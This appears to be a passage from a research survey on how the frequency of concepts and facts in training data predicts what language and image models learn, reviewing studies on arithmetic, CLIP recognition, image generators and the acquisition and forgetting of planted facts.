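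GPT-4 sometimes wrote down wrong letters but still gave the right word. For common words, this happened in 55 of 100 cases with a shift of 13, compared with 34 of 100 with a shift of 4. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that the model can also recall the answer directly from the coded word, so it can be right even when its calculation is wrong.

Both readings seem partly right, at least for ciphers. The frequencies came from a public web corpus, not GPT-4's own training data, but an error in them is unlikely to explain a jump at exactly the shift people use most.

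The distinction between recalling stored answers and following a single procedure may be too simple to describe how language models do arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) changed or switched off individual components of four models, including GPT-J, and observed the effect on the answers. In Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers, roughly 1.5% of the neurons in each layer, accounted for most of the arithmetic performance.

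Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One becomes active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and makes answers in that range more probable. For 226 − 68, several such neurons each add a little to the probability of 158, and together they make it the most likely answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor a memorised list of problems.

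Each rule covers many problems, so a model could correctly solve a problem it had never seen. When Llama 3 made mistakes, it had enough relevant rules, but they added too little to the probability of the correct answer. If rules become stronger with more training examples, a model would be more accurate on common kinds of problem even without storing the answers. The researchers chose the types of rule by looking for patterns that people can recognise, and they studied models that treat a number such as 226 as one token. A model that splits numbers into digits might work differently.

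### The gap in larger and smaller models

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, introduced a family of models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, that all read the same text in the same order. They repeated the arithmetic tests on checkpoints of these models, recounting the numbers in the text that each checkpoint had read. With four solved examples in the prompt, the performance gaps for multiplication were:

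| Training steps | 160 million parameters | 1 billion | 2.8 billion | 12 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 | 2.8 | 7.8 | 12.6 | 13.2 |
| 39,000 | 7.0 | 11.8 | 33.6 | 29.0 |
| 65,000 | 4.0 | 12.8 | 34.4 | 47.0 |
| 91,000 | 11.2 | 11.0 | 46.4 | 58.0 |
| 117,000 | 4.0 | 11.0 | 66.6 | 72.4 |
| 143,000 | 8.6 | 12.8 | 66.0 | 75.6 |

The small models have a small accuracy gap between common and rare numbers because they rarely get any of the answers right, however common the numbers are. Biderman and colleagues therefore describe the correlation with frequency as an emergent property of larger models. They report a sudden change after 65,000 steps, but the multiplication gaps seem to have grown more gradually, since both of the larger models in the table already had gaps of around 30 points at 39,000 steps.

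A small gap can thus mean either that a model fails at everything or that it has mastered the task. As the number of examples increased, GPT-J's gap on decades and years rose from 14.3 to 38.8 points and then fell to zero. Anyone comparing different models' gaps also has to look at overall accuracy.

The Pythia results also provide evidence about the order of learning, because they follow the same models through training. As the larger models improved, they pulled ahead on common numbers first. Frequency could explain this order, but so could difficulty, if the models learned easier problems first. Training every model size on the same text removes many differences between models, but it doesn't control for the fact that multiplying by 10 is easier than multiplying by 47.

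*Numeracy in Large Language Models* repeats an earlier claim that arithmetic accuracy depends far more on the frequency of the numbers than on model size. This is hard to accept as a general rule, because in the Pythia results frequency made little difference until the models were large enough to do some of the arithmetic.

### Which training text contributes to the answer

Much of the text that contains the number 24 has nothing to do with multiplication, so it may be more useful to count the documents that show how to multiply. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried to identify which documents contribute to a model's answers.

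One study ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on how two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, answered 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. It used influence functions, which estimate, without retraining the model, how much the probability of an answer would change if one training document had more or less weight. The mathematical questions included two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, which the smaller model solved by writing out its steps.

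The researchers then looked for the answers in the 500 most influential documents for each question. With the smaller model, they found the answer for 55% of the factual questions, but only 7.4% of the mathematical ones. With the larger model, the figures were 30% and 0%.

The sample did contain some of the relevant calculations, but they had little influence on the answers. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, a search found at least one of the intermediate results in documents outside the 500 most influential. Documents that influenced one mathematical question tended to influence others that needed the same procedure with different numbers, while factual questions mostly drew on separate documents. Many of the influential documents worked through similar problems or gave the method as a formula or computer code.

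This is fairly good evidence for a general procedure, but Ruis and colleagues chose only problem types that the models solved at least 80% of the time. GPT-J got barely a third of its multiplications right, and a model at that stage may depend much more on familiar examples. The researchers also sampled only a small part of the training data, so they could have missed rare but influential documents. They think this is unlikely, and they don't deny that reasoning can depend on the statistics of the training text.

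In *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024) matched phrases in questions with related phrases in the answers, counted how often each pair occurred together in the Pile, and tested whether the Pythia models gave higher probabilities to the more common pairs. On TriviaQA, the correlation was above 0.35 and grew with model size. They found no significant correlation on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems.

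Wang and colleagues conclude that models rely more on memorisation for factual questions and more on generalisation for reasoning. The evidence for mathematics is weaker than it seems, because the Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the GSM8K problems and so had little skill to trace back to their training text.

Their translation results are more useful. Larger models translated better from languages whose phrase pairs were more common in the Pile, but the probabilities they gave to particular phrases didn't correlate significantly with those counts. Training on more relevant text may have improved the models' general ability to translate without making them repeat the most common pairings. If so, frequency can predict how well a model performs a skill even when the model isn't retrieving stored answers.

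### Testing models that rarely make mistakes

GPT-J, GPT-Neo and Pythia all date from before 2025, and the tests required them to give the answer immediately. Their results don't show whether the accuracy gap between common and rare numbers persists in a model that multiplies two-digit numbers almost perfectly. Repeating the original test on such a model wouldn't show this either, because at 99% accuracy the gap can't be much more than 10 points even if every mistake involves the rarest numbers.

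A better test would use numbers long enough that the model still makes mistakes, and would match common and rare numbers for size, roundness and number of carries. It could also measure the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, which may vary with frequency even when the answer is always right.

Researchers can avoid the problem of matching by choosing the training data themselves. In *Nothing from Something* (2026), small models train on arithmetic problems that never contain a zero and are then tested on problems that do. Some of the models first train on ordinary web text, either filtered or unfiltered, so that the researchers can control for what the models learn about mathematics from that text.

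## Visual concepts: recognition and the number of training images

For models that learn from captioned images, researchers count visible things, such as goldfish or a particular type of aircraft. Most of the evidence concerns CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, and similar models that other groups trained on public data.

### How CLIP matches images to captions

CLIP consists of two neural networks. One turns an image into an embedding, and the other turns a caption into an embedding of the same length. Each training step takes a batch of images with their captions and measures how similar every image's embedding is to every caption's. The training algorithm then adjusts both networks so that each image becomes more similar to its own caption and less similar to the others. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*,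 give the full formula. The loss for one image is:

loss = −ln [ exp(*s*(own caption)/*T*) / the sum over all captions in the batch of exp(*s*(caption)/*T*) ]

Here *s* is the similarity between the image and a caption, and *T* controls how much a difference in similarity matters. The total also includes the same quantity computed for each caption, with its own image as the correct match.

To classify an image with the model, a researcher writes a caption for every possible answer, such as "a photo of a goldfish", and picks the caption most similar to the image. This is called "zero-shot" recognition because the model needs no labelled examples from the test. The 400 million web images used to train such a model probably include many goldfish, so "zero-shot" does not mean that the object was absent from the training data.

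### Counting concepts in both captions and images

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, measured how much this performance depends on the number of relevant training images. They collected 4,029 concepts from 27 test sets: 17 for classifying images, 2 for matching images with captions, and 8 for generating images from text. Most are objects, but some are scenes or activities such as brushing teeth. They counted how often each concept appears in five pretraining datasets, the largest of which has 400 million image-caption pairs. They then tested 10 CLIP models and 24 text-to-image models.

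Captions sometimes mention things that aren't in the picture and leave out things that are. The researchers therefore searched the captions for each concept's words and separately ran an image-tagging program, RAM++, on the pictures. They counted a picture and its caption only if the concept turned up in both.

This precaution matters more for some datasets than others. The image and caption shared no concept in 5% of pairs in LAION-400M, a large collection of web images, and in 36% of pairs in YFCC-15M, which comes from the photo-sharing site Flickr. The researchers checked 200 pairs from each of four datasets by hand and got similar results.

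### The log-linear result

Average accuracy rose roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the count, as Kandpal and colleagues had found for trivia questions. The pattern held for different datasets, model designs and ways of wording the captions. It also held when the researchers counted only captions or only images. The following table gives classification accuracy for one CLIP design, ViT-B-16, trained on two of the datasets:

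| Matched images of the concept | Trained on CC-12M (12 million pairs) | Trained on LAION-400M (400 million pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.5% | 51.8% |
| 1–10 | 25.6% | 52.1% |
| 10–100 | 32.1% | 57.1% |
| 100–1,000 | 45.7% | 61.3% |
| 1,000–10,000 | 57.1% | 70.7% |

From the second row to the last, each tenfold increase in images adds about 10 points on average for the model trained on CC-12M and about 6 for the model trained on LAION-400M. With CC-12M, each further 10-point gain therefore takes about ten times as many images, which is why Udandarao and colleagues say that linear improvements require exponentially more data.

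The table also shows that a concept's count isn't enough to predict accuracy. With 1 to 10 matched images, the model trained on LAION-400M was right about twice as often as the one trained on CC-12M, even though those images were a much smaller share of its data. The comparison is rough because the concepts with that count differ between the two datasets. Still, a model probably learns something useful about a rare bird from the many images of other birds in a large dataset, and a forecast would have to account for this.

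For image generators, the main result uses an automatic score of how attractive the pictures are. This is a poor test of whether the model has learned a concept, because a picture of the wrong bird can be attractive. Existing human ratings showed inconsistent trends, so the researchers ran a small study. Six people compared Stable Diffusion portraits of 360 public figures with real photographs. The portraits were more accurate for people who appeared more often in the captions, and the trend was again log-linear.

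### Two controls

Models may do well on common concepts because the training data contains near-copies of the test images. To check this, Udandarao and colleagues used a model trained on a LAION dataset of 200 million pairs from which the 50 million most similar to the test data had been removed. Accuracy fell substantially, but the log-linear relation remained. Pairs were removed for their similarity to images from ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes, so more near-copies of images from the other test sets may have remained.

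The second control used a model trained on 30 million pairs of computer-generated images and captions. Concept frequencies in this dataset differ from those on the web, but they still predicted accuracy. This makes it less likely that the result depends on a peculiarity of web data.

Neither control changes the number of images of one concept while keeping everything else the same. Concepts that are common in both web and synthetic data could also be easier to recognise, and the controls wouldn't reveal this.

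### "Let It Wag!" and rare concepts

Udandarao and colleagues also built a test called "Let It Wag!" from 290 of the rarest concepts. These concepts include eggnog, the wormsnake and several types of aircraft, and their median count in LAION-400M is about 98. The researchers gathered 130,000 test images, mostly from after January 2023 to reduce overlap with the training data, and checked the labels by hand.

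All 40 CLIP models they tested did worse on this set than on ImageNet. The researchers report a difference of up to 20 points, but their full results show gaps of between about 12 and 37 points. For high-capacity models, the fitted line has a slope of 1.58, so a model that scores 10 points higher on ImageNet tends to score about 16 points higher on the rare concepts. This suggests the gap narrows as models improve.

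The slope combines models trained on different data. The effect of size is clearer among models that all trained on LAION-2B, a dataset of about 2 billion pairs:

| Parameters | ImageNet | "Let It Wag!" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 151 million | 66.6% | 41.8% | 24.8 points |
| 428 million | 75.3% | 51.0% | 24.2 points |
| 986 million | 77.9% | 59.0% | 18.9 points |
| 2.5 billion | 80.1% | 63.5% | 16.6 points |

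Larger models are much better at recognising rare concepts. However, the gap between scores on the rare concepts and the easier test should narrow somewhat as scores on the easier test approach 100%. The choice of training data can also matter as much as size. A model with 428 million parameters trained on DataComp, another web dataset, scored 63.0% on the rare concepts, nearly matching the 2.5-billion-parameter model in the table.

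### Objections to the straight line

Some concepts are harder to recognise than others. A night snake is harder than a goldfish, for example, because it looks like many other snakes. In *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that an ImageNet class's frequency in the training data correlated only weakly with CLIP's accuracy on that class. The correlation was even weaker for models trained on more data. They suggest that differences in difficulty explain many of the remaining errors, and that some labels are too ambiguous for more data to help. For example, ImageNet has separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses".

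Wen and colleagues also propose a reason why frequency affects CLIP less than ordinary image classifiers. An ordinary classifier chooses among all the classes at every training step, which biases its predictions towards common ones. CLIP chooses only among the captions in the current batch, where many common classes may be absent. When the researchers gave ordinary classifiers a random subset of the classes to choose from at each step, the classifiers' predictions became less biased towards common classes.

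This seems to conflict with *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models* (Parashar, Lin and colleagues, 2024), which reports a strong correlation between class frequency and ImageNet accuracy. The paper measures frequency by counting captions that contain any synonym of a class name, after using a language model to discard irrelevant captions, such as those about a "tiger shark" when the class is "tiger". CLIP's average accuracy on ImageNet is between 60% and 80%, but it recognised night snakes less than 10% of the time.

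The difference probably comes from averaging. Parashar and colleagues, like Udandarao and colleagues, grouped concepts of similar frequency and plotted the average for each group. Suppose three groups average 40%, 50% and 60%, but the concepts within each range from 10% to 90%. The averages lie on a straight line, but the count is a poor predictor of the result for any one concept.

Udandarao and colleagues partly address this with 95% confidence intervals, which are wider at high frequencies. They attribute the extra variation, and some dips in accuracy there, to ambiguous words such as "watch" and broad categories such as "dog". But a confidence interval describes the uncertainty in an average, and a forecast about night snakes would require knowing how much individual concepts vary.

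Parashar and colleagues avoided the problem of visual difficulty by keeping the test images the same and replacing each class name with its most frequent synonym in the training captions. For example, "cash machine" became "ATM", which is ten times as common in LAION. Accuracy improved overall, even compared with carefully hand-designed prompts. Since the images hadn't changed, the new names must have caused the improvement, though a common synonym might also be clearer.

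Another objection is that the main plots leave out concepts with a count of zero. Udandarao and colleagues excluded them because, like Kandpal and colleagues, they thought the zeros might be counting errors. The general trend remained when Udandarao and colleagues added these concepts back. In the smaller datasets, accuracy was clearly lower on zero-count concepts than on those with 1 to 10 images. For the LAION-400M models there was almost no difference, and the largest model got 60.4% on zero-count concepts and 58.9% on those with 1 to 10 images. The low end of the curve is therefore uncertain, because either the counting method missed many images or the model could recognise things it had hardly seen.

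Finally, as with trivia questions, the line must flatten as accuracy nears 100%. In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) observed this flattening in their best models. They fitted a logistic curve, which is nearly straight in the middle and flattens at both ends, making it more sensible for extrapolation than a straight line.

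### How many images a generator needs

A log-linear relation describes gradual improvement, so forecasting acquisition also requires a threshold. In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) estimated how many training images Stable Diffusion needs before it recognisably imitates a person's face or an artist's style. They were interested in privacy and copyright, but their question is close to asking when the model learns a concept.

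The ideal experiment would train many models with different numbers of images of the same person. Verma and colleagues estimated that this could cost around $10 million for a single concept, so they compared different people and artists in existing models. They used four sets of 400 concepts, generated 1,000 images for each concept, and measured how closely the generated images resembled the training images. They then ordered the concepts by number of training images and used a statistical procedure to find where the average resemblance first jumped.

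| Model | Celebrities | Politicians | Classical art styles | Modern art styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5 | 364 images | 234 | 112 | 198 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 527 images | 369 | 185 | 241 |

The model needed fewer images to imitate politicians than to imitate celebrities, perhaps because politicians more often appear alone in their pictures. One celebrity had 706 images in the training data but was alone in only 6 of them, and the model imitated her poorly. The actor Thandiwe Newton seemed to be an exception because the model imitated her well from only 172 images, but another 12,177 images used the spelling "Thandie Newton".

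Version 2.1 needed more images, but its dataset was about two and a half times as large. As a share of the data, its threshold for celebrities was lower, about 90 images per billion compared with 160. Verma and colleagues attribute the higher counts to a different text encoder. They found nearly the same threshold for politicians in all the version 1 models, but those models were also trained on the same English-language dataset, so this result doesn't separate the encoder's effect from the data's.

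Human judgements of 40 celebrities agreed with the estimated threshold 82.5% of the time. This supports the threshold's rough location, but not necessarily a sharp jump there. The statistical procedure is designed to find a jump, and could find one even if the resemblance rose gradually. Verma and colleagues say their scores do show a large jump, whereas the small study of public figures by Udandarao and colleagues found a gradual improvement. The figures are best read as the range in which imitation becomes common in these models, which all predate 2025.

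### Unfamiliar combinations

Pairs of concepts far outnumber single concepts, and most pairs are rare. If a model needed many examples of every pair, no realistic dataset would be large enough.

Wiedemer and colleagues tested CLIP on real photographs containing sets of objects that never all appeared together in its pretraining data. The model had to find the right photograph for a caption, or the right caption for a photograph. It did almost as well as on familiar combinations. The researchers could predict its success from the geometric mean of the separate counts:

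average frequency = (count₁ × count₂ × … × countₙ)^(1/n)

If a photograph shows one object that appears in 10,000 training images and another that appears in 100, the geometric mean of their frequencies is 1,000. This mean is calculated by multiplying the counts, so one rare object lowers it considerably. By this account, a model trained on enough images of violins and enough images of canoes can handle a photograph of a violin in a canoe.

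Qu and Xie found that the combination matters too. They used pointwise mutual information, or PMI, which compares how often two words occur in the same caption with how often they would if they were independent:

PMI = log [ p(both words) / (p(first word) × p(second word)) ]

Researchers generated images of object pairs with a wide range of pointwise mutual information (PMI) and asked CLIP to name one of the two objects. Accuracy was 14 points higher for the 5% of images with the highest PMI than for the 5% with the lowest. Since PMI adjusts for the frequency of each word, the rarity of the individual objects can't easily explain this gap. It was only slightly smaller in the largest model (13.4 points) than in the smallest (14.8 points). Pasting a small picture of an unlikely object into a real photograph also reduced accuracy, by up to 10 points.

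The two results may be compatible because the tasks differ. In the matching task, recognising either object helps because the caption describes the whole scene, whereas in the naming task the second object is a distraction. Wiedemer and colleagues also counted a combination as new if its objects had never all appeared together, even if some pairs had. A reasonable conclusion is that counts of individual objects predict much of a model's performance on new combinations, but unusual surroundings still make familiar objects harder to recognise.

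### Changing the mix of training images

Developers can change how often rare concepts appear in training. The MetaCLIP datasets, for example, limit the number of images for each of 500,000 search phrases to 20,000. *PolyGen* (2026) explains that when a concept's count exceeds the limit *t*, each caption for that concept is selected with probability *t*/count. A limit of 20,000 would keep about one in fifty images of a concept that occurs a million times.

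Limiting the number of images per search phrase doesn't add images of rare things. Parashar and colleagues found that over half of MetaCLIP's search phrases still had fewer than 50 images. Even so, in tests by Udandarao and colleagues, models trained on MetaCLIP's 400 million pairs beat same-size models trained on LAION-400M by 6 to 8 points on "Let It Wag!" and 3 to 5 points on ImageNet.

Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training*, tested the effect of the mix more directly. They sorted images into clusters of similar pictures and drew from each cluster in proportion to its size raised to a power α. When α is 1, every image has the same chance of selection. When it is 0, every cluster contributes equally. If one cluster has a million images and another a thousand, the ratio between them is 1,000 to 1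 at α = 1 but only about 4 to 1 at α = 0.2. Every model saw 106 million samples in total:

| α | ImageNet | "Let It Wag!" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.5% | 19.5% |
| 0.2 | 39.2% | 20.2% |
| 0.6 | 36.9% | 17.5% |
| 1 | 33.8% | 13.4% |
| 2 | 19.4% | 5.1% |

In a run about six times as long, changing the mix raised accuracy on the rare concepts from 36.2% to 46.5% and on ImageNet by 3 points. This is stronger causal evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the frequencies directly. The method repeats images from small clusters, so the model sees rare concepts more often, but the number of distinct images of them does not increase. It also removes many similar images of common things, and some of the benefit may come from the greater variety.

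Other recent developers rebalance their training data. *JoyAI-Image* (2026), which describes an image generator, keeps every image in categories with fewer than 100,000 images and only some of those in larger categories. It also draws 20–50% more from categories where the model tests poorly. *From Corpora to Co-Evolving Capabilities* (2026) uses more than 280,000 tags to give rare concepts extra weight in training an image generator, and *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025) weights images by the inverse frequency of their concepts. For models like these, a concept's frequency on the web is a poor guide to its frequency in training, so a forecast would need counts from the final training mix.

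## How many exposures a fact needs, and when in training it is learned

Counts from natural text are a rough guide to how often a model was trained on a fact, because many of the counted documents don't state it. Researchers who want exact numbers invent facts that appear nowhere in the corpus and add text stating them to the training data. This lets them track every exposure and choose its wording and timing. They also decide which facts will be common, so they can rule out the possibility that common facts are just easier to learn.

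### Planting invented facts

*Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* used 2,048 facts about invented things, such as a company called Cultramive that sells silver-plated bicycles. The researchers prepared many differently worded documents for each fact, mixed them into ordinary web text, and tested the trained models on new multiple-choice questions. Models that had never seen a fact scored at about chance. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, as it does for natural facts and documents.

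In the main experiments, models with 360 million parameters saw each fact 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each of two languages, a range chosen to cover the part of the curve where most of the learning happens. In one of these models, trained on English and Arabic, an exposure in the other language was worth only 0.9% as much as one in the language of the question. In a model with 7 billion parameters, it was worth 5.9%. A hundred Arabic documents about a fact would therefore help the smaller model answer an English question about as much as one English document. Adding up mentions across languages will greatly overestimate the number of useful exposures.

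*What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026) reports that models trained on natural text rarely learned facts they had seen eight times or fewer, and that they reached successive levels of recall between about 10 and 100 exposures.

### Small gains that fade

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, tracked the effect of single exposures. They resumed training OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters and inserted 120 invented passages, including one about the fortieth government of Mars. Forty of the passages appeared ten times in the same words, 40 appeared ten times in different words, and 40 appeared only once. Repetitions of a passage were 100 training steps apart, or about 400 million tokens.

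After each step, the researchers measured the probability that the model assigned to the correct endings of test sentences. This probability rose quickly after every exposure, then fell slowly until the next one. In this setting, a model learns a fact when the probability rises more with exposures than it falls between them.

To measure forgetting, Chang and colleagues calculated how much of the total gain remained after the last exposure:

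share retained = (log *p* now − log *p* before the first exposure) / (log *p* at the last peak − log *p* before the first exposure)

The share of the gain that remained fell by a roughly fixed amount with each tenfold increase in steps since the peak. For the 7-billion-parameter model, at the middle training stage tested and with repeated identical text, that amount was about 25 percentage points. If 60% of the gain remained after 100 steps, about 35% would remain after 1,000.

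Extending the line to zero gives the amount of further training that would erase the gain completely. The following estimates are for reworded test sentences and models that had already trained on about 500 billion tokens:

| Model | Same wording at each exposure | Different wording at each exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 95 billion tokens | 87 billion tokens |
| 1 billion parameters | 39 billion tokens | 22 billion tokens |
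| 7 billion parameters, with one-sixteenth as much text per step | 3.1 billion tokens | 2.5 billion tokens |

Chang and colleagues infer a "learnability threshold". If the gap between exposures to a fact is longer than the time the model takes to lose what it gained from one exposure, the model starts from nothing each time and will never learn the fact, however long it trains. This would explain why rare facts are hard to learn. It would also mean that the threshold depends on training choices unrelated to the fact, such as the amount of text per step.

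The same reasoning applies to more common facts. Suppose the gain from each exposure lasts 95 billion tokens and the fact comes up every 10 billion. If the gains add up and fade independently, only the last nine or ten exposures contribute at any time, and the thousandth just replaces one that has faded. The fact's share of the corpus would then be a better predictor than its total count, because the share reflects how often the fact comes up.

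These estimates are quite uncertain. The researchers followed the models for only 1,500 steps after the last insertion, or about 6 billion tokens, so a figure of 95 billion is a long extrapolation. Forgetting also slows when developers lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, so late exposures would have a better chance of being retained. And because the study measured probabilities instead of having the models generate answers, it doesn't show how many exposures a correct answer requires.

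### Varied wording

Repeating a passage word for word raised the probabilities more at first than rewording it, but a thousand steps after the last exposure, the two methods had raised them by similar amounts. Chang and colleagues conclude that models forget more slowly when the wording varies. However, the difference is small in the 7-billion-parameter model, and at the 500-billion-token stage the 1-billion-parameter model forgot reworded passages at least as fast as repeated ones.

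Varied wording helped much more in other experiments. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes earlier work by Allen-Zhu and Li, who trained models on invented biographies containing sentences such as "[name] was born in [city]" and then on example questions. The models could answer questions about a fact only if the biographies had stated it in several sentence patterns, and more variety helped a lot.

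*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) taught Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, twenty invented facts, one after another. After the last fact, the model correctly answered 36.8% of questions about the first nineteen if it had trained on varied examples of each fact, and 2.9% if it had trained on a repeated statement of each fact.

The required number of exposures also depends on how the researcher words the question. In *The Cost of Compression* (2026), as a model with 32 billion parameters learned more planted facts, it began to fail on reworded questions before it failed on direct ones.

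### What a model learns before its first facts

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small models, mostly with 44 million parameters, entirely on invented biographies. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. For every person, the researchers kept some sentence patterns out of training and used them for testing, so a model couldn't succeed by repeating a memorised sentence.

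Learning happened in three phases. The models first learned general patterns quickly, such as which cities are common birthplaces. Performance then stayed flat for a long time, at the level of a model that knows these patterns but nothing about any individual. The models began to connect people with their own attributes only after this plateau.

The length of the plateau was nearly proportional to the number of people. Every person was equally common, so doubling the number of people halved each one's frequency. The plateau therefore ended after about the same number of exposures to each person, whatever the size of the population, though its end marks only the start of learning about individuals.

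The regularity no longer held when the researchers made some people appear more often than others, because the plateau became shorter even with the same total number of people. The reason seems to be that the model has to build a general mechanism for looking people up before it can store much about any of them. The model's attention component controls which earlier words affect each prediction. To predict a birthplace, the model has to attend to the person's name, and it learned to do this during the plateau. When Zucchet and colleagues gave a new model the attention patterns of a trained one, the plateau disappeared.

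A model can build this mechanism from the biographies of a few common people and then use it for everyone else. The number of exposures it needs to learn about a rare person therefore depends partly on how common the other people are. But if the frequencies are too unequal, learning suffers because the model overfits to the common people and seldom sees the rare ones. Zucchet and colleagues got the shortest plateaus when frequency fell as rank to the power of −0.6 to −0.8, which is somewhat more even than Zipf's law. They also got good results by training on a small group first and then on the whole population.

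### Rarer items can need fewer exposures

The effect of earlier learning can be very large. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, trained models on 100,000 random binary sequences, each 100 digits long. The sequences had no structure to learn, so a model could predict them only by memorising them. The frequency of the sequence at rank *k* was proportional to 1/*k*, following Zipf's law. The researchers counted a sequence as memorised when the model predicted 90% of its digits correctly.

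The rarer sequences needed fewer presentations. In models with 12 layers, the number fell roughly as *k*^−0.7. Dividing the number of presentations by how often they occur gives the learning time:

learning time ∝ *k*^−0.7 / *k*^−1 = *k*^0.3

Nguyen and colleagues give the same relation in general form, with learning time growing as *k*^(ρ − α), where ρ is the exponent for frequency (here 1) and α the exponent for presentations (here 0.7). Since 10^0.3 is about 2, a sequence ten times rarer takes only about twice as long to learn. The following table applies this to an imaginary sequence that needs 1,000 presentations, and to rarer ones in the same training run:

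| Frequency relative to the first sequence | Presentations needed | Learning time | Learning time if every sequence needed 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/10 | 200 | 2 | 10 |
| 1/100 | 40 | 4 | 100 |
| 1/1,000 | 8 | 8 | 1,000 |

In models with one layer, the exponent for presentations was −0.85, so a sequence ten times rarer took only about 1.4 times as long.

Rare sequences take longer to reach the threshold, and by then the model has become faster at memorising. Rarity itself doesn't make a sequence easier to memorise. An experiment that replaced all the sequences partway through training confirmed this. Accuracy fell to chance and then recovered much faster than it had first risen, and the largest one-layer model memorised some of the new sequences after a single presentation. As in the biography experiments, attention seems to provide a reusable way of identifying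 a sequence, while other parts of the network store its contents.

The number of presentations needed to learn a sequence stops falling beyond a certain rank, which is higher for larger models. If the number stays constant from there, a sequence ten times rarer will again take ten times as long to learn.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to facts in ordinary text, where a model also has to learn the language. The results of Chang and colleagues seem to conflict with it. An exposure raised the probability of an invented fact by about as much in a checkpoint trained on 170 billion tokens as in one trained on 1.5 trillion. Zucchet and colleagues, however, found that models learned about new people more easily as training went on.

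Models may get faster at memorising mainly at the start of training, which would reconcile these results. The 170-billion-token checkpoints were already well past this stage, and the 1-billion model learned much less steadily at that point than later. If this is right, the rule that a fact ten times rarer is learned twice as late may hold for facts learned early in a run, but it would underestimate how long it takes to learn facts acquired late in a long run.

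### Predicting the time for each fact

Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, tried to predict when a model would learn individual facts, using only statistics collected from the corpus before training. Each test pairs a correct answer with a wrong alternative. Suppose that a model has to continue "The capital of France is", with "Paris" as the correct answer and "London" as the alternative. The relevant statistics are how often each word occurs overall, how often it follows "is", and how often it follows "France is". For each of these, the margin measures how strongly the corpus favours the right answer:

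margin = log *p*(correct answer | preceding words) − log *p*(alternative | preceding words)

Picozzi calibrated the prediction on one set of facts and tested it on others. He counted a fact as acquired from the first training step after which the model's preference for the correct answer stayed above a threshold. The models were Pythia models of three sizes:

| Parameters | Typical error (base-2 logarithm of training steps) | Same error as a factor | Agreement on whether a fact was acquired |
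|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.77 | 1.7 | 79% |
| 160 million | 0.95 | 1.9 | 85% |
| 410 million | 0.96 | 1.9 | 81% |

These errors are medians. If the prediction for the largest model is step 10,000, there is about an even chance that the actual time lies between steps 5,100 and 19,500. The predictions are more accurate than guessing the same time for every fact, and they can separate facts learned early from those learned late, but they are too imprecise to order facts with similar predicted times. The test is easier than recalling an answer, since the model only has to rank "Paris" above "London".

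A model's average loss helped predict how many facts it had acquired. When Picozzi compared the 70-million-parameter and 160-million-parameter models at points where they had the same loss on new text, their totals typically differed by about 2 facts out of 300. The difference was about three times as large when the models were compared after the same number of training steps.

The kind of evidence matters as well as the amount. In an artificial language, Picozzi randomly assigned otherwise identical facts to "shallow" or "deep" evidence. A short stretch of preceding text is enough to favour the correct answer when the evidence is shallow, but when it is deep, the answers look equally likely until the model uses a longer stretch. Among the facts that the models learned earliest, those with deep evidence took about 4.3 times as many training steps as those with shallow evidence. In further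 tests with three model designs and two artificial languages, the ratio was between 1.75 and 2.86.

This is strong evidence against predicting learning time from counts alone, because the facts differed only in how the text revealed the answer. It may also help explain the accuracy of Picozzi's predictions for natural facts, since statistics on word sequences capture some of this difference and document counts don't.

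### Learning new facts after pretraining

Frequency in the original corpus can also affect what a model learns later. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* continued training a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model and Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 9,171 Wikipedia articles related to 100 people and places. The articles were more recent versions than those in OLMo's training data. After each pass through the articles, the researchers asked the models ten questions about each person or place, and counted that person or place as learned if the average score was at least 60%.

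They call frequency in the original corpus the strongest predictor of whether a model learned the updated facts. Models repeatedly learned and then forgot the facts about common people and places, and mostly failed to learn those about rare ones. The average scores give a different impression, however. The following figures are from each model's best checkpoint, with the gain over the original model in brackets:

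| Model | Common people and places | Rare people and places |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo, 7 billion parameters | 56% (+7) | 42% (+9) |
| Llama, 8 billion | 63% (+3) | 47% (+3) |
| Llama, 1 billion | 50% (+12) | 33% (+11) |

The gains were about the same in both groups. The common people and places started with higher scores, so a similar gain took more of them past 60%. Frequency still predicts which facts a model will know, but these averages aren't evidence that the models learned much more from the new articles about common subjects than from those about less common ones.

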